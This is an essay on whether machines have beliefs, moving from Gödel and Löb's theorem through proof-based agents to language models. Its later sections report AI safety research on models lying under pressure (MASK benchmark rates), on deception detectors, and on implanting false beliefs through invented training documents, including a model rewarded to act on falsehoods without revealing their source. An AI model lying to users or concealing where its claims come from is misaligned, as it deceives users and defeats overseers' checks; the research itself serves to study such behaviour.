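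Chalmers blamed the assumption that I know I am sound. He considered a believer that meets Löb's three conditions, reading B as "I believe" and replacing "proves" with "can assert with complete confidence". The believer knows basic arithmetic and asserts that it believes no contradiction. Gödel's method gives a sentence that the believer takes to be equivalent to "I do not believe this sentence". It can reason that if it believed the sentence, it would believe both that it did and that it did not. Since it holds that it believes no contradiction, it concludes that it does not believe the sentence, and so that the sentence is true. But having asserted the sentence, it must also assert that it believes the sentence, by the first of Löb's conditions, and so it contradicts itself.

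The argument does not assume that a program generates the beliefs. Any believer who met Chalmers's conditions would be unable to vouch consistently for their own consistency, so even if machines cannot do so either, this does not show that their beliefs are theorems. C. H. Whiteley made a simpler point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Other people can consistently assert the sentence but Lucas can't, even though nobody has shown that he is a formal system.

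Chalmers found Löb's three conditions reasonable, but acknowledged that someone could reject one of them instead of giving up the knowledge of soundness. These conditions are the ones that make belief most like provability. One of them requires the believer to assert that its beliefs obey modus ponens. The argument fails without this assertion, and many people know that they don't always draw the conclusion that follows from two of their beliefs.

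Schwarz (2025), in *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, restated Lucas's argument using the set of mathematical sentences that someone accepts as true. If her mind is a machine, a program can list this set, and its logical consequences are the theorems of a formal system. This version is more careful than premise 1 because it does not require her to accept all the theorems. Schwarz objected that it still assumes we can reason coherently about what we accept or know. His example was a sentence equivalent to "I do not know this sentence", which leads to a paradox in the same way as Montague's, whether or not a program could list what she knows.

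Schwarz said he had not come across this objection before, but Benacerraf had added something close to it as an appendix in 1967. Benacerraf's reconstruction of Lucas's argument used the principle that whatever he himself could prove was true. In the appendix he derived a contradiction from that principle and some plausible assumptions about proof, without supposing that he was a machine, and admitted that this cast serious doubt on his own results.

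Schwarz also tried to produce a paradox about belief that did not depend on a person's beliefs being true. He defined a formula expressing that a sentence follows, in Peano arithmetic, from sentences she believes. If a program could list her beliefs and they are consistent with Peano arithmetic, this formula obeys Löb's conditions. So her beliefs and Peano arithmetic together do not entail the sentence, written with this formula, that "0 = 1" does not follow from them. He concluded that she could not consistently believe that her mathematical beliefs were consistent.

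In April 2026 a reader pointed out a gap in this argument. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 can also believe that her mathematical beliefs are consistent. This belief is about her, and she can have it without believing, or even being able to understand, the long arithmetical formula that encodes the same fact. Schwarz acknowledged the gap but still suspected that there was a real paradox.

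The gap also affects the self-report version of the identification. A formula can be true of exactly the sentences that someone believes even if she does not think of her beliefs in terms of that formula. Benacerraf had noticed the same possibility for machines. If he was a Turing machine and did not know which one, he could go on asserting that he was consistent, as long as he did not express this in arithmetic with the provability predicate for his own program. The toy machine can assert its own consistency only in that way, because its language contains only arithmetic.

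## Belief as a guide to action

The toy machine uses its theorems only to derive more theorems, whatever it can assert about itself. Brent Meeker, who debated these questions with Marchal on a mailing list, thought that such a machine fails the most important test of belief.

In the 2012 thread that Tenneson started, Meeker said that much of the muddle about computation and consciousness comes from abstracting them out of the world. He preferred to think about Mars rovers, and said that we find out what a string of ones and zeros in a rover's memory means by seeing how it affects what the rover does. In his example, if a 10 (binary for two) in one of the rover's registers causes it to pick up two rocks, we know that "1 + 1 = 10" means that one and one make two.

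Evgenii Rudnyi asked whether this meaning was only a by-product of the engineers' work, since they know how their robot operates. Meeker answered that even a simple rover perceives and acts on things its engineers don't know about, and that a robot that learned from experience would become as unpredictable to them as a person. Dennett would expect the intentional stance to be useful when applied to such a robot.

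Meeker objected in December 2018 that Marchal's ideal machines include no concept of acting on beliefs, which is "the real test of beliefs". Marchal (2018) replied that he had no idea why this should be true, "except contingently", because he was using the machines to derive physics from arithmetic, not to model machines that act in our surroundings. He had similarly told Rudnyi in 2012 that he was seeking a theory of everything and could offer engineers only negative help, as the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational saves people from searching for a fraction equal to it.

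Marchal is entitled to study machines that do not act. But he assumes that people are machines and wants his results to apply to them, and people's beliefs guide their actions.

### Ramsey and Marcus

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey developed the idea behind Meeker's objection in the 1920s. In his essay "Truth and Probability", he proposed measuring a belief by how far someone would act on it rather than by how strongly they feel it, because people have hardly any feelings about what they take for granted. Suppose a traveller at a crossroads thinks the left-hand road is the correct one but isn't sure, and sees someone working in a field. The farther he would walk to ask the way, the less confident he is. In a later paper, Ramsey called a belief of the basic kind "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer".

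Ruth Barcan Marcus used a similar idea to argue against defining belief by assent to sentences. *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* lists some points on which philosophers agree. People can acquire, replace and abandon beliefs, and beliefs help to explain action, along with desires, needs and circumstances. The derivability version conflicts with the first point because the toy machine can never abandon a theorem.

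*Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible* (Richard, 2013) sets out Marcus's reasons. Animals and children who cannot yet talk have beliefs and make choices, and Marcus saw no reason to think that they use sentences to do so. So assent is not necessary for belief. It isn't sufficient either, because assent is only one of a person's actions and may not fit with the others. Someone who says she loves her partner but treats her partner badly is irrational, even if she has made no mistake in logic.

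By Marcus's own definition, someone believes that S if and only if, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if S were the case. Neither assenting to a sentence nor storing one is therefore enough for belief. According to *The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013), she also considered views centred on internal representations inadequate, though she was less explicit about this.

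Her definition seems to have trouble with arithmetic. Since 17 × 3 is 51 whatever happens, it is hard to see how acting as if this were so differs from acting in any other way. Richard answers that a belief involves dispositions towards the particular things it is about. A person who believes that someone threw a ball has dispositions that involve the thrower and the ball, but may have no dispositions that involve the number 51. A person who believes that 17 × 3 is 51 has dispositions that involve those numbers, or symbols for them. A dispositional account therefore need not treat all the truths of arithmetic as one belief, as Stalnaker does.

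Marcus also held that nobody can believe something impossible, although in her last paper on the subject she recommended this as a change in how we use the word "belief". She thought that an impossible belief could not help anyone achieve anything and would make a person's behaviour incoherent. This seems wrong for arithmetic. A tiler who thinks that three rows of 17 tiles make 61 will order 61 and have ten left over, but his behaviour makes sense once we know about his mistake. Richard also rejects her conclusion. His example is a dog that sees its piece of meat reflected in a stream and drops the meat to fetch the reflected piece, planning to carry off both.

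Richard thinks it is a mistake to define belief simply by dispositions, as Marcus does, because what someone is disposed to do also depends on how they are connected to the thing their belief is about. If John is hungry and believes that the steak in front of him is tasty, he will pick it up. He won't if he has the same belief about the steak but has only heard about it on television. The same is true of machines, and this matters a lot when one machine has to rely on another's proofs.

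### The mathematician who never uses her theorem

A number theorist may prove a theorem that has no applications and never mention it again. If belief is what guides action, she seems not to believe her own theorem.

Ramsey answered that a belief is something that would lead to action in suitable circumstances, just as a lump of arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody ever does. The number theorist would bet on her theorem if someone offered her good odds, and she would tell a student not to waste a year looking for a counterexample. Eric Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* adds dispositions to have certain experiences to these dispositions to act. If someone published what looked like a counterexample, the number theorist would be surprised, even if she did nothing about it.

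The number theorist can already use her theorem for whatever she happens to want, such as winning a bet or helping a student. In the toy machine, a theorem can affect only later lines of the printout. A defender of the identification might say that the machine also has unused dispositions, since we could connect it to a robot arm and write a program that moved the arm according to its theorems. But the machine would acquire that disposition only when we changed it by adding the new program, whereas arsenic is poisonous without any change.

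### Two programs that act on proofs

Other machines do act on what they prove. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied programs that decide how to play a game by searching for proofs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Each player earns a dollar more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version studied, the players are programs that can read each other's code, and they play only once.

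Earlier writers had suggested programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, but two such programs would defect against each other if their code differed even trivially. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if the opponent did the same, neither simulation would finish.

Barasz and colleagues describe a program called FairBot that avoids both problems. It searches for a proof from the Peano axioms that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. If Peano arithmetic is sound, as Smullyan argued, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

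It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet. If both cooperated, each would be responding correctly to the other, but the same would be true if both defected. Let A be the sentence "the first program cooperates with the second" and C the sentence "the second program cooperates with the first". As before, B means "is provable in Peano arithmetic". Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

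1. BC → A, and BA → C. This is how the two programs work.
2. (BA and BC) → (A and C). This follows from line 1.
3. B(A and C) → (BA and BC). A proof that both cooperate contains all we need for a proof about each.
4. B(A and C) → (A and C). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. A and C. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem, which says that if Peano arithmetic proves "if p is provable, then p", it proves p.

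There is therefore a proof that the second program cooperates, so the first program finds it and cooperates. The second program likewise finds a proof that the first cooperates, and cooperates too. The two programs do not need to have the same code. They can also use different axioms, provided that both systems can prove everything provable in some common system in which the argument works.

The result depends on which action requires a proof. Suppose each program instead defected if it could prove that the other would defect, and cooperated otherwise. If A and C now stand for the statements that the programs defect, the same five lines prove that both do.

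Smullyan's reasoner came to believe in his cure by a similar argument. The FairBots have good reason to accept line 4, because what they do when they find a proof makes it true, whereas the woman's belief about her fridge doesn't affect whether there is milk in it.

A real program must give up its search at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) proves that two FairBots still cooperate if their search limit is large enough, though one might expect them to search all the way to a limit such as 10 to the power 100, find nothing and defect. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by machine. Barasz and colleagues say their own work does not show that intelligent agents will cooperate in practice, because it assumes that the players exchange their code with perfect reliability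 and may require impossibly long computations.

### Whether FairBot believes what it proves

FairBot supports the derivability version better than the toy machine does. For any arithmetical sentence p, we can imagine an opponent that cooperates if and only if p is true. Barasz and colleagues represent the players as formulas of arithmetic, so the opponent needs no way to find out whether p is true. FairBot cooperates with this opponent if and only if it can prove p. If p is "there is no largest prime", FairBot cooperates, even if it has never derived that theorem before. So a FairBot with unlimited time is disposed to act on every theorem of Peano arithmetic, and on no other arithmetical sentence.

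The false axiom "B(0 = 1)" never harmed the altered toy machine, but it could harm FairBot. A FairBot with this axiom would cooperate with an opponent that cooperates if and only if 0 = 1 is provable from the Peano axioms. The opponent would defect, and FairBot would get nothing. We can explain this loss the same way we explain the tiler's ten spare tiles.

As with McCarthy's travel program, the ordinary reading gives the simplest explanation. If FairBot's goal is to cooperate with those who cooperate, it cooperates because it believes that its opponent will cooperate, and not only because it believes that this follows from FairBot's axioms.

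However, we have to choose this goal carefully. If FairBot wanted as much money as possible and believed that its opponent would cooperate, we might predict that it would defect and collect $3. When two FairBots meet, we can't tell which of the two outcomes to expect by attributing beliefs and goals to them. We need Löb's theorem for that, which means we are predicting them from their design. Attributing beliefs works better with simple opponents, such as one that always defects.

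FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues think this is a mistake that appeals to people only because they are tempted to anthropomorphise the programs. They compare it to someone having a cold. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, which would give it a small chance of causing a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Nobody thinks she should repay the virus by going out and infecting her friends.

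Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot meets the second condition, because it would find no proof that such a program cooperates. But Peano arithmetic can never prove that a sentence has no proof, so PrudentBot needs the extra axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent when it checks the second condition. Without this axiom, PrudentBot would defect even against a copy of itself. The limitation did not affect the toy machine's behavior, but here it would cost each player a dollar.

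### An agent that cannot trust its successor

Suppose a rover drives down a slope only if it has proved, from axioms about soil, wheels and arithmetic, that the slope is safe. Engineers offer it a new program with the same axioms and rule but a faster search. The rover may install the program only if it can prove that everything the program does will be safe.

The rover can prove from the new program's code that the program will never drive down a slope without first proving that the slope is safe. To conclude that a slope the program drives down is safe, the rover also needs the sentence "if there is a proof that this slope is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, the rover can prove this sentence only for slopes that it can already prove safe. It would therefore have to examine every slope in advance, which would leave little need for a faster program.

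Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). A "tiling" agent will approve the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. The rover can approve a successor that uses a suitably weaker system, because it can prove that whatever the weaker system proves is true. But that successor could approve only a still weaker one, and so on.

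The rover can accept any particular conclusion if the new program shows it the proof, because it can check the proof. But it can't rely on proofs it hasn't seen. As with John and the steak, what the rover is disposed to do depends on both what a thing is and what kind of access the rover has to it.

Nik Weaver proposed a repair that changes the rover's rule for acting but not its axioms. The rover may act if it has proved that an action is safe, or proved that this is provable, or proved that it is provable that this is provable, and so on. It could then approve a successor that acts only on direct proofs. But it still could not approve one that used the new rule, unless it knew how many layers of "it is provable that" the successor might rely on. The repair shows that a machine's theorems do not determine what it will act on, since two rovers could prove the same sentences and approve different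 successors.

### Does an agent believe the logic it runs on?

People on an online forum disagreed about whether the rover already has the belief it needs. In *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an agent builds a second agent to help it achieve a goal, and both reason in a logic L. The post argues that any agent must believe its own logic is sound, since otherwise it would have no reason to act on its proofs. The agent cannot prove this in L, but the post argues that it doesn't need to, and that an agent that trusts its own proofs can trust the same kind of proof from another agent, which removes the obstacle.

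A critic asked what the agent would do differently because it believed L was sound. If that belief became a new axiom, the agent would have a stronger logic. It could then trust agents that used L, but not agents that used the same stronger logic as itself. If the belief stayed outside the logic and changed nothing, the agent would behave as before and would still reject its successor. The poster replied that the agent's reasoning would not change, and that the mistake was requiring the agent to prove its own soundness.

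The critic borrowed the word "alief", which the philosopher Tamar Gendler had coined for automatic attitudes that can conflict with someone's beliefs. The woman who keeps stepping back on the glass skywalk, for example, alieves that it is dangerous. The critic used "aliefs" for the axioms and theorems that inform an agent's action, and "beliefs" for those it explicitly endorses. In this usage, an agent that runs on L alieves L but does not believe it. The poster welcomed the distinction but used "beliefs" for what the agent can prove in L, and "aliefs" for those beliefs together with the agent's assumptions about how its proofs bear on the world. The critic pointed out that this was almost the opposite of the first usage, in which an agent's theorems were its aliefs.

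Ramsey and Marcus would look at what the agent does. Whenever the rover proves that a slope is safe, it drives down, so it acts as if its proofs were reliable. This supports the poster, and it would mean that the rover believes something it cannot prove. But when the rover has to choose a successor, it turns down a program that would rely on the same kind of proof. A person who trusted her own method of checking slopes would normally be willing to hire someone who used it equally carefully. The rover has only some of the dispositions of something that trusts its proofs, so it seems better to say that it follows a rule than that it believes the rule is reliable. McCarthy similarly distinguished a program that uses modus ponens from one that believes it.

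The poster could give the rover the missing dispositions by adding a rule that it may install any program that acts only on proofs in L. That would be a reasonable design if L is sound, and it would be the kind of change the critic was asking for. The rover would then trust its successor because of the new rule, not because of anything it had proved.

### Acting without proof

In machines such as FairBot and the rover, provability partly fills the role that Meeker found missing from Marchal's machines, because a theorem can combine with a goal to produce an action, and a false theorem can make the action fail. But provability does not come in degrees, unlike the belief that guides Ramsey's traveller. If the rover has excellent evidence that a slope is safe but cannot prove it, it treats the slope as it would treat a cliff. A person would weigh the risk against the benefit of going down, and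 might take the risk to escape a storm but not to collect another rock.

Engineers could let the rover prove sentences about probability, such as "there is a 99% chance that this slope is safe", and give it a rule for weighing chances against benefits. It would then act sensibly on a theorem, but it would not have proved that the slope is safe. Its confidence that the slope is safe would correspond to a number in the theorem.

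*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle Löb's theorem poses to trusting a successor does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, but the paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that choose the option with the best average outcome, weighted by probability. Such an agent can approve a successor because it expects the successor to choose well, without first proving that everything the successor proves is true.

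## Attributing beliefs to language models

The agents in *Understanding Trust* use probabilities to choose actions. A language model also calculates probabilities, but for the next word of a text. It calculates them from the text so far, called the context, and a very large set of numbers fixed during training. A chatbot picks a likely word, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

A chatbot will print that the earth is roughly a sphere if someone asks what shape it is, and that the earth is flat if they then ask for a speech by the president of a flat-earth society. On the output version of the identification, it believes both. We could exclude speeches, but as with suppositions in a proof, we would then have to know what the machine was using a sentence for. On the derivability version, the model would believe almost every sentence. A language model has no axioms, and the nearest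 thing to its theorems is the set of sentences it would print in response to some prompt, which includes almost any sentence people ask it to copy out.

### Belief as what predicts the model

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) adopts a version of Dennett's definition, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the system does. Programmers already attribute beliefs this way. When a coding assistant keeps suggesting the wrong commands, they say it thinks they are using a different tool, correct it in the prompt, and expect better commands.

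By this definition, the chatbot that gave the flat-earth speech does not believe the earth is flat, because attributing that belief to it would lead us to make bad predictions about how it answers the next question about flight routes.

The intentional stance is harder to apply when we don't know what a system wants. Smith and colleagues point out that we can usually guess an animal's goals, such as food or safety, and work out from its actions what it believes. It is much less clear what a language model wants, if it wants anything. We could also check the chess program's remark about queens against its moves, but a chatbot that only converses produces nothing but text. If it contradicts itself, we have two pieces of text and no obvious reason to prefer one.

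Attributing beliefs to a model is also difficult because the context can change them. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini, in the instructions it receives before a conversation, that it was a different model, Qwen. They then found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, although strong evidence or unusually forceful prompts sometimes worked. Telling Gemini to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and neither did asking it to be a more implausible character. They concluded that Gemini was probably not just following instructions, and that the original prompt had changed what it believed about itself. That change would be reasonable, since a model has little other evidence in a conversation about which model it is.

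But models also take descriptions of a situation as instructions to play a role. In another prompt, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House, and it has an incident there to hide. When the President arrived and asked whether the documents were secure, Gemini assured him that they were and narrated the scene, beginning "I snap to attention". It seemed to be writing fiction. If so, its assurance is no better evidence of what it believes than an actor's line is of what the actor believes.

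Both prompts tell the model who it is, and their form doesn't show which will change its beliefs and which will start a role-play, so Smith and colleagues had to test this by continuing the conversation. After prompts like the one about the secret service, Gemini almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini when they told it to stop role-playing.

### Neutral questions and pressure

The secret service prompt comes from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which tests honesty by comparing what models say under pressure with what they believe. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided that this answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. This is the output version restricted to favourable conditions.

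The benchmark has 1,500 examples, each about a proposition whose truth is known, such as one about the US poverty rate in 2020. A human-written pressure prompt gives the model some reason to say something false, for example by requesting a press release that would read better with another figure. In separate prompts, the model is asked about the same proposition neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it is also asked two indirect questions. If the neutral answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief about the proposition. Otherwise, it counts as lying if its answer under pressure contradicts its belief. Evasive answers don't count as lies.

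Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63%. Models trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and more consistent ones, but to be less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

On the output version, none of these models lied, because they changed their minds when they were given the pressure prompt. To check that the benchmark was detecting lies, Ren and colleagues followed GPT-4o's answers with a question meant to remove the pressure, and recorded whether it admitted to having lied. Its admissions and denials agreed with the benchmark in 83.6% of the cases that the benchmark had classed as clearly honest or dishonest. If the model had changed its mind, it would be hard to explain why it so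 often disowned its answer a moment later.

Role-play would explain this as well as lying does. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the benchmark's prompts were likely to occur in real use. The larger, newer models rated most of them unconvincing, and when asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that the question itself may have made these answers more likely.

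*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that there are no neutral questions for examples where the prompt supplies the facts, as in the secret service example. For these examples, the benchmark assumes that the model believes the facts in the prompt rather than measuring its belief. That is reasonable if the model treats the prompt as information, but not if it treats the prompt as the opening of a story.

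This criticism affects the benchmark's judgments about lying more than its measure of belief. Someone who correctly answers several phrasings of a factual question probably believes the answer, even if she later plays a character who denies it. A model's neutral answers would be much weaker evidence of belief if the model were also playing a role whenever it gave them.

### Implanted facts

Researchers can learn more by giving a model a false belief and checking where it appears. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 falsehoods, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible news, and others contradicted basic science. One was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

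They compared three ways of implanting a falsehood in a model. The first was to state it in a prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was to edit the numbers in the network that seemed to store the original fact. The third was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the falsehood were true and mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

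Slocum and colleagues tested how widely a model applied the falsehood by asking it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Models that had the falsehood in their prompt used it in these tasks, as did models trained on the documents, but models whose networks had been edited usually did not.

The researchers then challenged the models, either by telling a model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense, or by having a second model argue with it for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the falsehood. The models trained on documents generally kept it, except for the most absurd claims, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. When the researchers made Qwen 3 32B reason for longer before answering, it still rarely rejected what it had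 learned.

The output version cannot distinguish a prompted model from a trained one, because both print "450°F" when asked. The difference matters a great deal on Marcus's account, because only the trained model is disposed to act as if cakes bake at 450°F in most of the situations the researchers tried.

Some models acted on a trained belief in some tasks but not in others. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used this false law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated the law, it correctly marked the law as false. Stalnaker could say that the model has two belief states, which guide it in different situations. By Smith and colleagues' definition, it has the belief only to some extent, because attributing the belief to it predicts how it solves problems but not how it proofreads.

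Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any statement placed under a special label in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many falsehoods, with each falsehood stated under the label before a document that assumed it. They then tested the model on falsehoods that were not in its training data. One was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. A user might then ask for an itinerary for visiting Canada's capital that accounts for the altitude.

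An answer counted as a success only if it relied on the falsehood and the model never cited the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate for new falsehoods was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 falsehoods and 86% after training on 10,000. But when a user twice objected that reliable sources contradicted the falsehood, the model stuck to it less often than models trained on documents about that one falsehood.

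Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded a version of the model for acting on the falsehood without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on several tests, but they acknowledge that it may only have learned not to mention its source. When they write that a model "believes" something, they mean that it behaves as if it does. They do not claim that the model believes statements about its own situation, because behaviour alone cannot show whether it believes them or is going along with them.

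An interpretationist could reply that a model that went along with a statement in every task, under every kind of pressure, would believe it. But none of these models does that. For real models, "believing" and "going along" predict different behaviour in some situations, and finding those situations may take a lot of testing.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that behaviour is poor evidence of belief in language models. Ramsey's method of measuring belief by offering bets fails, for example, because a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. But researchers can read and alter every number in the network, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses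 to choose its output.

The usual tool is a probe, a small separate program that receives some of the network's internal activity while it processes a sentence, but not the sentence itself. The probe learns from examples to tell true sentences from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for concluding that it has found something like belief, all of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

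- Accuracy: on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, the representation mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- Coherence: it respects logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it marks the negation as false, and it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. It also works for sentences joined by "and" or "or".
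- Uniformity: the same representation, read in the same way, works for different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the representation guides what the model prints.

The conditions have to be met together. Accuracy alone is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences with "not" in them, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had evidently found some feature that accompanied truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone is not enough either, because other properties, such as being true and easy to verify, can follow much the same logical pattern.

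A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. To rule this out, researchers can change the representation and see whether the output changes. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that it had developed an internal representation of the board. When they altered this representation, the network's moves changed. This is good evidence that the network used its representation of the board, but it doesn't establish the same for representations of whether sentences in general are true.

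Slocum and colleagues tested their implanted falsehoods with a probe trained on general knowledge. The probe classified most of the falsehoods as true and the corresponding facts as false, both in models trained on documents and in models that had only read the falsehood in a prompt. But the prompted models often abandoned the falsehood under pressure. If the probe was detecting belief, the prompted models' belief lasted only as long as the context supported it.

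The researchers also trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. In models trained on invented documents, it detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still have believed the falsehoods that the probe detected, because the documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that surprise.

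Sutradhar and Roger used a different method, which translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it is tending towards, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false statement from its prompt, but in their trained model they were no more prominent than for a true statement. This counts against the idea that the trained model was privately rejecting what it said, although an actor absorbed in a part need not keep thinking that his lines are false.

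The toy machine would do well on the four conditions. Its record of printed lines is perfectly accurate and consistent, and it uses those lines to decide what it can print next. But Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain how a system succeeds at what it does, and the toy machine's rules fully explain its success.

### Agents that keep notes

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that some systems built from language models have beliefs. Their main examples are language agents, which combine a model with files of observations, goals and plans, and a program that lets it act. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put several of these agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent's initial description gave it the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plans.

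According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, such an agent believes p when its memory file contains a sentence that means p and the program gives that sentence the right influence. The agent then meets Marcus's condition for belief, because it is disposed to act as if p were so. An interpretationist would also attribute beliefs to it, because those conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party. The agent even meets Fodor's conditions, since the stored English sentences serve as its language of thought, with meanings and effects on behaviour roughly like those that everyday psychology expects of beliefs.

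They acknowledge that some theories of belief may not count language agents as full believers. On Schwitzgebel's view, an agent without conscious experiences could be at most a borderline believer. Psychofunctionalists define belief by its role in a scientific theory of the human mind, and a language agent may work too differently from a human mind to qualify.

By contrast, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that our willingness to take the intentional stance toward a system is no evidence that it has intentional states. People readily see pursuit and fear in a film of moving triangles, and users credited ELIZA, a simple early chatbot, with understanding them. More fluent machines may only strengthen the illusion. Freire and colleagues also report Goddu and colleagues' view that language models have no genuine beliefs because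 they generate language without grasping meaning or truth.

A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller supports that view. An octopus listens to the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the pair. It chats convincingly until a reply depends on connecting words with things it has never observed. Unlike the octopus, language agents receive reports of what is happening around them, though in Smallville those reports are also text.

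Freire and colleagues describe Dennett's stance as a practical strategy with no implications for what a system is really like. That description fits his 1971 paper, but not his later claim that such systems really are believers. The triangles are not a good counterexample to the later claim, because viewers interpret movements they have already seen, as we did with the lectern. But someone who knows about the party can predict whom the agent will talk to next. The critics are right that finding it natural to say "the machine believes" proves nothing, but they would need a different argument against someone who thinks that having beliefs consists in being reliably predictable in this way.

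Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggest understanding what chatbots say as role-play. This also raises a problem for language agents. The file that sets an agent's goals specifies who the model is, much as the secret service prompt did, so the model may only be playing a character who wants to hold a party. One answer is that the believer is the whole agent, including its files, just as the body and the distant computer together were the best candidate in Peacocke's example. Also, if an actor playing a host kept inviting people and arranging activities for them, it would become hard to maintain that he had no party in mind.

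This answer works less well for a chatbot, which normally keeps a role only for the length of a conversation. McCarthy wanted a machine's beliefs to change for good reasons and not too fast. An agent whose memory file persists across days can meet that condition more easily than the underlying model, which takes on a different character as soon as someone changes the prompt.

### Manuscripts and proof checkers

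In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language for proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

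A Lean user has to write the theorem as a formal statement and supply a proof in the same language. The checker accepts the proof only if every step follows by Lean's rules from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the file. It plays the same role for Lean as Gaifman's formula "y is a proof of x" plays for the toy machine.

The checker does not establish that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript, so a person or another program has to compare the definitions with the English. Suppose a manuscript claimed to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but the Lean file mistakenly defined "prime" to mean "odd". The proof would be trivial, because every such number is 1 plus another odd number. Lean would correctly accept it, but Goldbach's conjecture would still be open.

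The manuscript states its theorem as a mathematician would. Whether the model thereby asserts the theorem depends on whether chatbots can assert things, which is disputed, and OpenAI's warning shows that the company isn't itself vouching for every result. The checker's acceptance is better understood as a report that one formal sentence follows from others, since if a user adds a false axiom to the file, the checker will accept what follows from that too.

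We have little reason to attribute beliefs to the checker, since we can predict what it will accept from its rules. The model is a harder case. If it believes a theorem, it should be ready to use the theorem for other purposes, as the number theorist was with hers. A manuscript the model has written is only weak evidence of this readiness. Writing the manuscript does not change the model's parameters, so in a new conversation without it, the model might output that the problem is unsolved.

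The model may also have something like belief about statements that have not yet been proved. A long proof usually requires intermediate results, and anyone looking for the proof has to choose which ones to attempt. If a model regularly chose statements that turned out to be provable, we could predict its choices by supposing that it expected those statements to be true. The checker has nothing comparable, because it does not distinguish a promising conjecture from a hopeless one until someone supplies a proof.

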